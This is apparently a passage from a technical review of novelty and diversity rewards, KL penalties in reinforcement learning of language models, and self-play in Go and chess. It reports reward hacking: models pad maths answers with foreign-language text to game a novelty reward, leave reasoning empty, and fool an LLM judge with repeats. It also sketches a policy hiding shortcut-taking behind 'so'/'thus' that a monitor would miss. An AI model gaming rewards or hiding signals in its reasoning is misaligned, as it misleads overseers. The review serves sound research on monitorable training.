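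Adding the quality term raised the quality score but lowered the score for whichever other property the researchers were training. In a human test with 15 participants and 320 comparisons, the version trained for novelty, diversity and surprise beat every baseline, and the version that also included quality did slightly worse. The test covered four prompts from a single task, and participants judged only creativity. They saw each model's four answers with the highest automatic scores, so the test is weak evidence about typical output.

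Ismayilzada and colleagues also noticed that their models were more likely to give unsafe or toxic answers, even when prompts didn't ask for them. Their data included tests in which people invent ways to take revenge or sabotage someone. The models became harder to predict, though their language stayed easy to read.

### Rewarding answers that differ in meaning

The method above learns from a fixed set of human answers. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own, so a reward for diversity can push it towards text that nobody has written. DARLING, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, rewards differences in meaning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a classifier decides which of them say essentially the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that it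 differs from, and its reward is

reward = quality × diversity

Suppose a model writes four jokes, and the reward for each is its quality multiplied by the fraction of the other jokes it differs from. Two of the jokes make the same pun and have a quality of 0.9. Each differs from two of the other three, so its reward is 0.9 × 2/3, or 0.6. A third joke has a quality of 0.8 and differs from all the others, so its reward is 0.8. An answer with a quality of zero gets no reward, however unusual it is.

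Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on everyday requests. In the table, the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to a standard one, corrected for length. The other columns give NoveltyBench's count of distinct answers.

| | Win rate, 8B model | Distinct answers, 8B | Win rate, 70B model | Distinct answers, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 31.9% | 5.28 | 44.6% | 2.95 |
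| Quality reward only | 48.7% | 2.08 | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 | 80.4% | 4.26 |

Training for quality alone made the smaller model much more repetitive. DARLING restored its variety and improved its quality score further. Li and colleagues attribute the quality gain to wider exploration during training. On competition mathematics, DARLING raised the share of problems that a 4-billion-parameter model solved on the first attempt from 23.4% to 26.9%, and the share it solved at least once in 128 attempts from 53.4% to 61.0%.

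The figures for everyday requests probably overstate DARLING's diversity, because its classifier and NoveltyBench's were trained on the same human-labelled pairs. One printed example also suggests that DARLING can add unwanted explanation. A user asks for one shop that sells leather wallets and says there is no need to explain. The original 70B model answers "Amazon" four times. The DARLING version names three different shops in four replies, but adds several lines of reasons each time.

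### Rewarding improbable words

Li and colleagues used a trained classifier to compare the meanings of answers. They also tried replacing it with a much simpler count of 4-grams, which are sequences of four consecutive tokens. They then measured an answer's diversity as the share of its 4-grams that appeared in none of the other answers.

In mathematics, the model often exploited this novelty reward by adding text in another language or remarks about how difficult the problem was. These additions put unusual 4-grams in the answer without changing the solution, and they made the text less legible. First-attempt accuracy fell to 22.5%, compared with 23.4% without a diversity reward.

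On everyday requests, the same 4-gram reward did about as well as DARLING on judged quality, though it produced fewer distinct answers (3.59 against 5.49). The mathematics results were probably different because the checker there looked only at whether the final answer was correct. For everyday requests, a reward model scored the whole answer, so irrelevant or foreign text would probably have lowered the score.

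Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, measured what happens to quality as wording becomes more original. They defined originality as the share of a text's n-grams (sequences of four, five or six tokens) that never appear in the model's training data. This requires access to that data, so they used OLMo and Pythia, two families of models with public training sets. GPT-4o scored quality, and its scores correlated moderately with human ones. Novelty was the harmonic mean of the two:

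novelty = 2 × originality × quality / (originality + quality)

The harmonic mean stays low if either originality or quality is low. A text with originality 0.9 and quality 0.1 scores only 0.18, while a text with 0.5 on each measure scores 0.5.

Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often, increased originality throughout, but novelty rose and then fell as the text deteriorated. Prompts that asked for novelty also increased originality but lowered quality somewhat. Larger models and further training could improve either originality or quality without reducing the other. In a comparison of a single pair of models, instruction training raised the 7-billion-parameter OLMo's originality from 0.41 to 0.71 and its quality from 0.39 to 0.62 on a poetry task with five-token sequences.

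This is consistent with NoveltyBench, where heavily trained models gave answers that varied little. Padmakumar and colleagues compared each text with the training data, while NoveltyBench compares a model's answers with one another. A model that always gives the same original answer scores well on the first measure and badly on the second.

Even original, well-written text may contain no new idea. In *Interrupting the Loop*, Ono Filho (2026) changed how a model picks its words without retraining it. When the model was fairly uncertain about the next token, the program favoured candidates whose meaning was far from the recent text, excluding any with less than a twentieth of the top candidate's probability. The share of four-token sequences absent from the training data roughly doubled, but the ideas showed no detectable difference. The improbability of prompts far from anything a person would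 normally write brought no benefit either. Ono Filho also cites a study by Saakyan and colleagues, in which experts judged about 91% of the most unusually worded expressions not to be creative.

Changing the subject every few hundred tokens did raise judged surprise, but the judge was easy to mislead. Ono Filho inserted the same four opening phrases in rotation, and the model learned to repeat what it had written after each phrase the last time. The judge, another language model, was given only the previous 600 tokens, so it often mistook repeated passages for new ones. It rated these passages highly for surprise and especially for connections between ideas. With the repeats removed, the gain in connection fell from 2.37 points to 0.71 on a ten-point scale, while the gain in surprise fell only from 1.42 to 1.19. A judge of novelty therefore needs a record of what came before, such as the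 archive used in novelty search.

### Rewarding a change of belief

Surprise can also apply to claims instead of words. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) uses surprise to guide a system that explores scientific datasets without a research question. Language models propose a hypothesis, write code to test it and analyse the result. The reward depends on whether the result changes a model's estimate of how likely the hypothesis is to be true.

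To find out, the program asks the model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true, first without the experimental result and then with it. It turns the counts into two beta distributions, which are curves that show how plausible each probability from 0 to 1 is:

prior = Beta(1 + a, 1 + 30 − a)

posterior = Beta(1 + a + b, 1 + 60 − a − b)

Here a and b are the numbers of "true" answers before and after. Bayesian surprise is the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior. In the original version, the search reward was 1 if the average belief crossed 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

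Suppose the model says "true" 24 times before the experiment, which gives an average belief of 0.78. If it says "true" only 3 times afterwards, the average falls to 0.45 and the search earns the reward. If it says "true" 12 times, the average falls to 0.60 and the search earns nothing, even though the belief has changed a lot. In February 2026 the researchers replaced this rule with a reward that grows with the size of the change.

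A tree search uses the reward to choose which lines of enquiry to extend, and each new hypothesis builds on the earlier ones in its branch. The reward isn't used to train the model. Across 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses for each, this search found 5–29% more surprises than other search methods.

Agarwal and colleagues then compared this reward with three others, which came from asking the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. Some novelty-search systems similarly ask a model what people would find interesting. Three people rated each of more than 500 hypotheses.

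| Reward used in the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model says it is surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model says it is interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model says it is useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Changes in the model's answers predicted human surprise far better than its stated opinion did. But people did not find the more surprising hypotheses any more interesting or useful. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too subjective to guide a search. A simpler explanation, also consistent with the figures, is that surprise adds little to the value of a finding. The raters, whom the paper calls domain experts, were online participants with advanced degrees in science, engineering or mathematics, but many of the datasets came from economics and behavioural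 science.

A mistake in the analysis can be as surprising as a discovery, so this reward needs a reliable check on the experiments. Two annotators examined 175 experiments from one dataset and found that about 98% were valid and correctly carried out. People can check the experiments because each hypothesis is an ordinary sentence with code that tests it.

### Which rewards keep a reader in the objective

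Rewards for perplexity or unseen word sequences measure only how improbable the text is. They can rise when the language changes but the idea isn't new, so any safeguard for legibility has to come from another part of the objective. Creative Preference Optimization provides one by training on answers that people wrote and rated. The mathematics version of the 4-gram reward had no such safeguard.

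For everyday requests, DARLING bases its diversity score on human judgment, using a classifier trained on people's judgments of when a second answer is worth having. For mathematics, another language model supplied those judgments. The Creative Adversarial Network's art signal is a weaker safeguard for legibility because it checks whether a picture resembles paintings, not whether anyone can interpret it.

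AutoDiscovery rewards findings that change a model's beliefs, not odd wording. A finding that every specialist already knows still earns the reward if the model's earlier belief was wrong. About a third of the hypotheses that were surprising by this measure did not surprise the human raters.

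## The KL penalty and what reinforcement learning does without it

Novelty search and creativity objectives reward difference directly, while reinforcement learning on language models usually rewards only a good result. The classic recipe also adds a KL penalty, but several 2025 recipes for training reasoning models dropped it. A short derivation shows how the penalty affects the way a model writes, and what is left unconstrained without it.

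### The objective and its optimum

With the penalty, training tries to maximise

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β × D(π‖π₀)

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the reference model, x is a complete text and r(x) is its reward. E is the average over texts the policy generates, and β is the penalty per nat of divergence from the reference model. If β is 0.1, one more nat of divergence improves the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.1. Some game-playing programs use the same idea to keep their search close to human play.

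The best possible policy is

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) over all texts, which makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Rearranging the formula gives r(x) = β log(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β log Z. Putting this in place of the reward in J cancels the reference model and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β × D(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the optimal policy.

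Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior belief by the likelihood of new evidence and rescales the result. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) is the likelihood, and π* is the updated belief. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that a strong penalty makes the update modest, while under a weak one the reward counts almost as established truth. Any text to which the reference model assigns zero probability also has zero probability under π*, whatever its reward.

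Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the text with the highest reward, or on several texts if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward. They cite work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which training on a reward made models less fluent or more repetitive.

In practice, a training program estimates the divergence from the tokens that the policy writes. For each one it computes

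q/p − log(q/p) − 1

where p is the policy's probability for the token and q is the reference model's. In the earlier yes-or-no example, a "yes" contributes 0.143 and a "no" contributes 2.391. Weighted by how often the policy writes each word, they average 0.368 nats, which is the exact KL divergence.

### Three ways of writing a solution

Suppose a reference model reasons in plain English 90% of the time, in shorthand 9% of the time and in a mixture of languages 1% of the time. English and shorthand each earn an average reward of 0.8. Mixed-language text happens to reach the right answer every time and earns 1.0. The formula gives these optimal policies:

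| | English | Shorthand | Mixed languages | Average reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.802 | 0 |
| β = 0.1 | 84.6% | 8.5% | 6.9% | 0.814 | 0.08 nats |
| β = 0.02 | 0.41% | 0.04% | 99.55% | 0.999 | 4.56 nats |

At β = 0.1, the extra reward of 0.2 multiplies the odds of mixed text by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. At β = 0.02, it multiplies them by exp(10), or about 22,000. Mixed text becomes the majority once β falls below about 0.044. So the penalty determines how much extra reward a move to less readable text requires, but doesn't prevent the move.

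English and shorthand earn the same reward, so their exponential factors cancel and English stays ten times as common as shorthand at any positive β. With no penalty, the optimum in this example is to write only mixed text. If all three styles earned the same reward, every combination of them would be equally good under the unpenalised objective, so training noise and side pressures would determine the ratio of English to shorthand.

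This can happen in GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used training algorithm. It samples a group of answers to each problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If every answer is correct, all the differences are zero and the reward causes no update. A KL penalty would still pull the ratio of the styles back towards ten to one. Without the penalty, a chance shift in the ratio can persist.

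Details of a training algorithm that look unrelated to style can still put pressure on it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that GRPO divides each answer's update by the answer's length. If a correct English solution takes 1,000 tokens and a correct shorthand solution takes 200, each shorthand token is reinforced five times as strongly. Among wrong answers, the division favors longer ones, because each of their tokens is penalized less. Liu and colleagues removed the division in their variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right").

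### Why reasoning recipes dropped the penalty

Liu and colleagues also set β to zero. They argue that the penalty's main purpose disappears when a fixed rule checks the answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a model trained on human preferences. That model is reliable only for text similar to its training data, so the penalty keeps the policy near such text. A program that compares a final answer with the known solution doesn't have this limitation.

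Dropping the penalty also saves memory and computation, because the reference model no longer has to process every answer. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the reference model accounts for a fifth of the computation in reinforcement learning.

*DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the penalty as unnecessary, arguing that a model moves far from its starting point anyway when it learns long reasoning. The recipe took a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to 50% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 30% for plain GRPO. But the published breakdown attributes the gain to other changes, such as skipping problems that the model always or never solves, and has no entry for removing the penalty. The result shows that training can work well without the penalty, but not how much removing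 it helped.

Both arguments concern accuracy. The checker tests only the final answer, so nothing in the reward keeps the model's language close to the reference model's, as the penalty did. A model can also exploit a rule-based reward through the form of its reasoning. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), a model sometimes left its reasoning section empty and gave only an answer. After the researchers added a reward for length, some of its answers included extra empty sections.

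DAPO still uses clipping, which limits how much a token's probability can usefully change in one round of training. With DAPO's upper limit of 28%, a token at 1% can rise to about 1.28%. The limit is measured from the policy at the start of each round, not from the original model, so clipping slows change but doesn't cap the total. A token that rose by the full 28% each time would go from 1% to over 90% in 19 rounds.

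Some damage to legibility has causes other than the missing KL penalty. DAPO reports that very long answers often contained gibberish and repeated words. GRPO's length averaging gave each token in those answers little weight, so training did little to discourage them. Weighting all tokens equally made the growth in length healthier without restoring the penalty.

### Keeping the penalty but moving the reference model

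ProRL, a 2025 method for prolonged reinforcement learning, keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey that has since been updated, reports that ordinary training stalls after a few hundred steps because the policy has moved so far from the fixed reference that the penalty dominates the objective. ProRL therefore makes a copy of the current policy the new reference and restarts the optimiser, which tracks recent updates.

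*Scaling Up RL* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes the same approach. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, with a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.0001. They found that the penalty kept training stable and stopped the model from settling too early on a narrow set of answers. They suggest that other groups could drop it because those groups mostly started from raw base models, whose behavior needs to change. NVIDIA's starting model could already write coherent reasoning, so staying near it was more useful.

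The researchers reset the reference model when test scores fell or stopped improving. Over the whole process, scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. The KL penalty didn't prevent every breakdown in the text. In the third of eight runs, answers suddenly grew longer because the model kept repeating itself and failed to stop, so the researchers added a separate penalty for that.

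Resetting the reference weakens the link to the original model. In the example above, suppose each round of training at β = 0.1 reaches its optimum and the reference then moves to the new policy. Each round multiplies the odds of mixed text by 7.4. Over five rounds, its share rises from 1% to 7%, 36%, 80%, 97% and finally 99.55%, the same result as a single round at β = 0.02. Each round stays close to its own reference, but the policy ends up far from where it began. English would remain ten times as common as shorthand throughout, although both would become rare.

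A very small β also does little to constrain the model if training reaches the optimum. At β = 0.001, an advantage of 0.01 in average reward would give mixed text its 99.55% share. GRPO's rescaling of rewards changes the exact figures, but a penalty this small mainly affects the outcome when average rewards are nearly equal. Real training usually stops well before the optimum, so the penalty's actual effect has to be measured experimentally.

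### Results with and without the penalty

The results vary by task. In the visual-spatial study, training easily collapsed without the penalty, and β = 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. In *APO* (2025), a model that reasons about images learned faster without the penalty and led for most of the training, but its reasoning scores later fell while those of the penalised model kept rising. The penalised model also did consistently better on general tests.

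In translation, *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) found that answers tended to grow longer without the KL penalty. Most of the improvement in quality came before that growth, so the extra text gave people more to read with little benefit to the translation.

*AGPO* (2026) tested KL penalty coefficients (β) of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Training without the penalty (β = 0) gave the best first-attempt accuracy on all five tests, but only by small margins, such as 30.1% against 28.5% for β = 0.001 on AIME 2024. Performance still fell noticeably when training without the penalty continued for hundreds of steps.

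Published recipes from 2026 therefore differ. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO's objective by default, with no KL penalty, and AGPO's researchers also recommend setting the penalty to zero. Shen and colleagues keep the penalty, with β = 0.001. For rewards learned from human preferences, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) still describes a limit on KL divergence as the consensus. Leading companies may train their commercial models differently from these research recipes.

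### How far unpenalised training moves a model

A model trained without the penalty can still stay close to its starting point. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that had no KL penalty and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. For the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning kept the model closer to its starting point and left its older abilities almost intact.

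The likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains on text the model wrote itself. Shenfeld and colleagues checked this with two more methods on the science questions. One imitated the model's own correct answers and behaved like GRPO. The other learned from good and bad answers from other sources and behaved like supervised fine-tuning. Using bad answers in training made little difference.

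A toy task shows why a network can learn something new while staying close to its original behaviour. A small network is trained to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, but its output is a digit, so any even digit is a correct answer for a picture of a 4. Many different patterns of answers therefore earn full marks, and reinforcement learning arrived at one near the network's original pattern. Supervised fine-tuning instead pulled the network towards whichever correct labels the researchers happened to choose.

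In this toy task, the KL divergence from the original network almost fully predicted how much the network forgot about another task (R² = 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit). The fit was weaker in language models (R² = 0.71). The best predictor was the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the usual penalty, so it gives more weight to outputs that the original network often produced and the trained network rarely does.

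Shenfeld and colleagues also give a theoretical explanation. If a model writes many answers and a program discards the wrong ones, the remaining distribution is closer to the original, in KL divergence, than any other distribution that is always right. They prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the closest successful policy that the network can represent. If English, shorthand and mixed text were always correct, they would keep their shares of 90%, 9% and 1%. A KL penalty gives the same result as β shrinks towards zero. Training can therefore preserve a ratio that the unpenalised objective does not determine.

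Real training only approximates this. The proof describes idealised steps that reweight the model's answers and then fit the policy to the result. Ordinary gradient steps behave differently, even in a very simple policy with one adjustable score per style. If English is at 90% and shorthand at 9%, the score for English rises ten times as fast because the model samples it ten times as often. As long as some other answers still fail, the ratio of English to shorthand grows beyond ten to one. This helps readability when English starts ahead, but it would favour shorthand if shorthand started ahead.

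Even the closest successful policy may be far from the starting model. If only mixed-language text solved a problem, the closest policy that always succeeded would write only mixed-language text and would be 4.6 nats away. *Sparse but Critical* found that most token choices barely changed in training without a KL penalty, which fits the idea that reinforcement learning implicitly stays close to the starting model. However, Shenfeld and colleagues tested only moderate-sized models and say that how the largest models behave is unknown.

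### Does training leave the base model's range?

In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new ways of reasoning or only makes existing ones more frequent. The best-known case for the second view is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

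Suppose a base model solves problem A half the time and problem B once in a hundred attempts, and that after training it always solves A and never solves B. Averaged over the two problems, pass@1 rises from 25.5% to 50%, while pass@256 falls from about 96% to 50%. The trained model is more reliable but solves fewer problems.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model could solve about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart within 128 attempts. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 very hard problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result.

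The study also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's answers. They resembled answers it was already likely to write, although this check used only two problems with 16 answers each. Learning from a stronger model's written solutions, however, widened the range of what the model could do. So imitation can take a model further from its starting abilities than training on reward does.

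Many of the models behind this evidence came from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), whose objective includes a KL penalty. Yue and colleagues left the penalty out of their own runs, where pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Adding a penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Penalizing divergence from the base model therefore doesn't guarantee that the trained model keeps the base model's variety.

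Shen and colleagues cite two studies that reached different conclusions. Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning combines existing skills into new ones, and Sun and colleagues (2025) saw sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others.

Shen and colleagues published their own test in July 2026, using chess because a program can check every move. They trained language models of up to a billion parameters on human games, then on worked examples of reasoning written as sequences of moves. They then applied reinforcement learning to puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move was right. They estimated the probability of each legal move before and after this stage, averaging over 128 samples of reasoning per puzzle.

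On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, which the researchers call tail discovery. It also more often strengthened a wrong favourite while the correct move stayed outside the top three. These opposite effects help explain why single-attempt accuracy improved while pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models. A uniform sharpening of the model's earlier preferences explained the changes only moderately well.

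These experiments used a small KL penalty (β = 0.001), so they show that rare behaviour can become common despite the penalty, but not what would happen without it. The reasoning consisted entirely of chess moves, so the study provides no evidence about changes in ordinary language.

The chess results are compatible with much of what Yue and colleagues found. A move with a 1% probability rarely appears in a model's normal play, but it has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 256 attempts. If training makes the move common, researchers can describe it as either a discovery or something already within the model's range. Legibility depends more on frequency than on range. The mixed-language text in the example above was always within the reference model's range, but a reader would notice when its share rose from 1% to 99%.

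### When the reward itself is wrong

For learned rewards, the penalty has a second job, which is to limit the damage from errors in the reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this damage in models based on GPT-3. A large reward model played the part of human judges and labelled pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels and optimised a policy against them. As the policy moved away from its starting point, its score from the large model first rose and then fell, even as its score from the small one kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the true score followed

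R = d × (a − b × log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The peak comes where log d equals a/b − 1, and further training against the same reward makes the answers worse.

A KL penalty did not raise this peak. At a given distance, it raised the score from the small model but did not measurably improve the true score. Its effect on the true score was like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

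The safe distance depends on how much preference data there is. Aouad and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that the true gain cannot exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, then 300,000 comparisons can support about 13.3 nats. Ten times as many comparisons add only 2.3 nats. Beyond that point, more divergence cannot raise the limit on true reward and risks exploiting errors. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, a curve of this general form explained 97–99% of the variation in performance.

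If the reward is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount, a policy can earn a high average reward without giving better answers, even when its KL divergence from the reference model is small. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows. Suppose one in a trillion of the reference model's texts gets a mistaken reward of at least a million. A policy that writes such texts once in 100,000 attempts raises its average reward by about 10, but its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.00015 nats. The quality of almost all its answers is unchanged.

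The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails, so the result describes what could happen with some rewards more than what happens with those in use. A reward limited to values between 0 and 1, such as a correctness check, can't produce the effect. They also prove that with light tails, weakening the penalty can improve true quality without limit, but only if the reward's errors are independent of true quality, which they doubt is the case in practice.

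### Small distances and large changes in meaning

Even with a perfect reward, KL divergence measures changes in the probability of text, not changes in what a reader learns from it. Gao and colleagues note that a small, well-targeted change can substantially alter behaviour while adding little KL, and that other changes add KL without affecting the reward.

For example, suppose a reference model begins its final sentence with "so" or "thus" equally often, regardless of what it did earlier. After training, the policy writes "so" whenever it has taken a forbidden shortcut and "thus" whenever it hasn't. The word now signals whether the policy took a shortcut, but a person reading the sentence would see nothing unusual. This change adds 0.69 nats to the KL divergence per answer, which is less than 0.001 nats per token in a 1,000-token answer.

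Suppose another policy starts every answer with a polite English phrase that the reference model used once in a thousand answers, but is otherwise unchanged. Its KL divergence from the reference model is 6.9 nats, ten times as large, yet the text is just as easy to understand. By KL alone, this harmless habit is the larger departure, so only direct experiments can establish whether a penalty keeps reasoning monitorable.

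## Self-play in games: strong play that people find hard to predict

A KL penalty keeps a policy near a human prior, but programs trained entirely by self-play have no human prior. They learn a game by playing with copies of themselves, guided only by the rules and the results. This has produced superhuman play in Go and chess. In cooperative games, it tends to produce programs that work well with their own copies but badly with people.

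### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, first learned to predict expert moves and then improved through self-play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and used no human games (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*).

AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a search runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, using the network to decide which lines to explore. Because it looks ahead, the search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

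loss = (z − v)² − Σ q(a) × log p(a)

plus a small term that limits the size of the weights. Here z is the result (+1 or −1), v is the network's estimate of it, p(a) is the network's probability for move a, and q(a) is the probability that the search gave the same move. The first part improves the estimate of the winner, and the second pulls the network's first guesses towards the search's choices. A better network then makes the next search stronger. The search and the rules supply all the training targets, so no human examples are needed, and the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner.

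After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict moves in amateur human games, then tested both networks on professional games.

| | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Human-trained network | 54.3% | 0.207 |
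| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The self-play program was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours, although it was worse at predicting professionals' moves. It was also better at predicting who would win the professionals' games.

The gap in move prediction was only about five percentage points. AlphaGo Zero's first choice matched the professional's about half the time, and the larger network matched more often after 40 days of training than the smaller one did after three. So more self-play does not necessarily take a program steadily further from human play.

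An average like this can hide rare but important moves. The best-known is AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it.

### Uninterpretable, or only unfamiliar?

People may fail to predict a move because they could never understand the reason for it, or only because they are not used to such moves. Researchers have studied this with AlphaZero, which applies the same training method to chess.

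In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network. They ran positions from human games through it and fitted simple linear formulas, called probes, to predict each concept from its internal activations. The concepts included king safety, threats and whether a player could capture the queen. Many came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine that judges positions by a hand-written method.

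A probe halfway through AlphaZero's network could predict Stockfish's overall score with an r² above 0.75. The researchers also estimated how much each piece contributed to AlphaZero's evaluations, and the values settled close to the conventional ones that beginners learn.

Even some of the probe's errors made sense. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring formula can leave out such captures because Stockfish's search handles them separately.

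The probes recovered some concepts poorly, especially ones about pawns. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Probes of this kind can find only concepts that people already have.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for new ones. They compared the line of play AlphaZero chose in a position with lines its search had rejected, and looked for a direction v in the network's activations such that

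v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Here z⁺ is the activations along the chosen line and z⁻ those along a rejected one. The method favours directions that involve few neurons.

They then filtered the candidates in two steps. The first kept only teachable concepts, meaning that a weaker, earlier copy of AlphaZero trained on examples of the concept got better at new examples. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept only novel concepts, meaning that patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct them better than patterns from human games, and removed 27.1% of the rest.

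Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
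| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because the sample was small and the puzzles varied in difficulty. Studying the solutions may also have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general, and there was no comparison group to rule this out.

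In one puzzle, the unfamiliar part was a bishop's indirect route. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen later and come out ahead. Without that advance, the sacrifice would have lost. Every part of this plan has an ordinary chess explanation, and the grandmaster understood the bishop move after seeing the analysis.

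Understanding an explanation is easier than predicting the next move, though. Even after studying, some of the best players in the world missed AlphaZero's move about half the time. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

Go professionals have had longer to adapt. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a superhuman program to rate 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. The quality of moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016–2017. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Other things being equal, new moves scored 0.61 points lower than familiar ones on the study's quality index before superhuman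 programs appeared, and 0.09 points lower afterwards.

Memorising the programs' moves can't fully explain this. Quality also rose among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from the program's choice, and among moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game has reached a sequence nobody has played before.

*Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that supports the view that the programs caused the improvement, which the timing alone doesn't prove. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to such a program, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Human and AI choices have also agreed much more often since 2017, partly because people changed how they played.

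### Why cooperation is harder

In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. An optimal strategy guarantees at least a certain result against any opponent, so it doesn't matter whether the opponent understands it. In a cooperative game, however, the result depends on what the partner expects.

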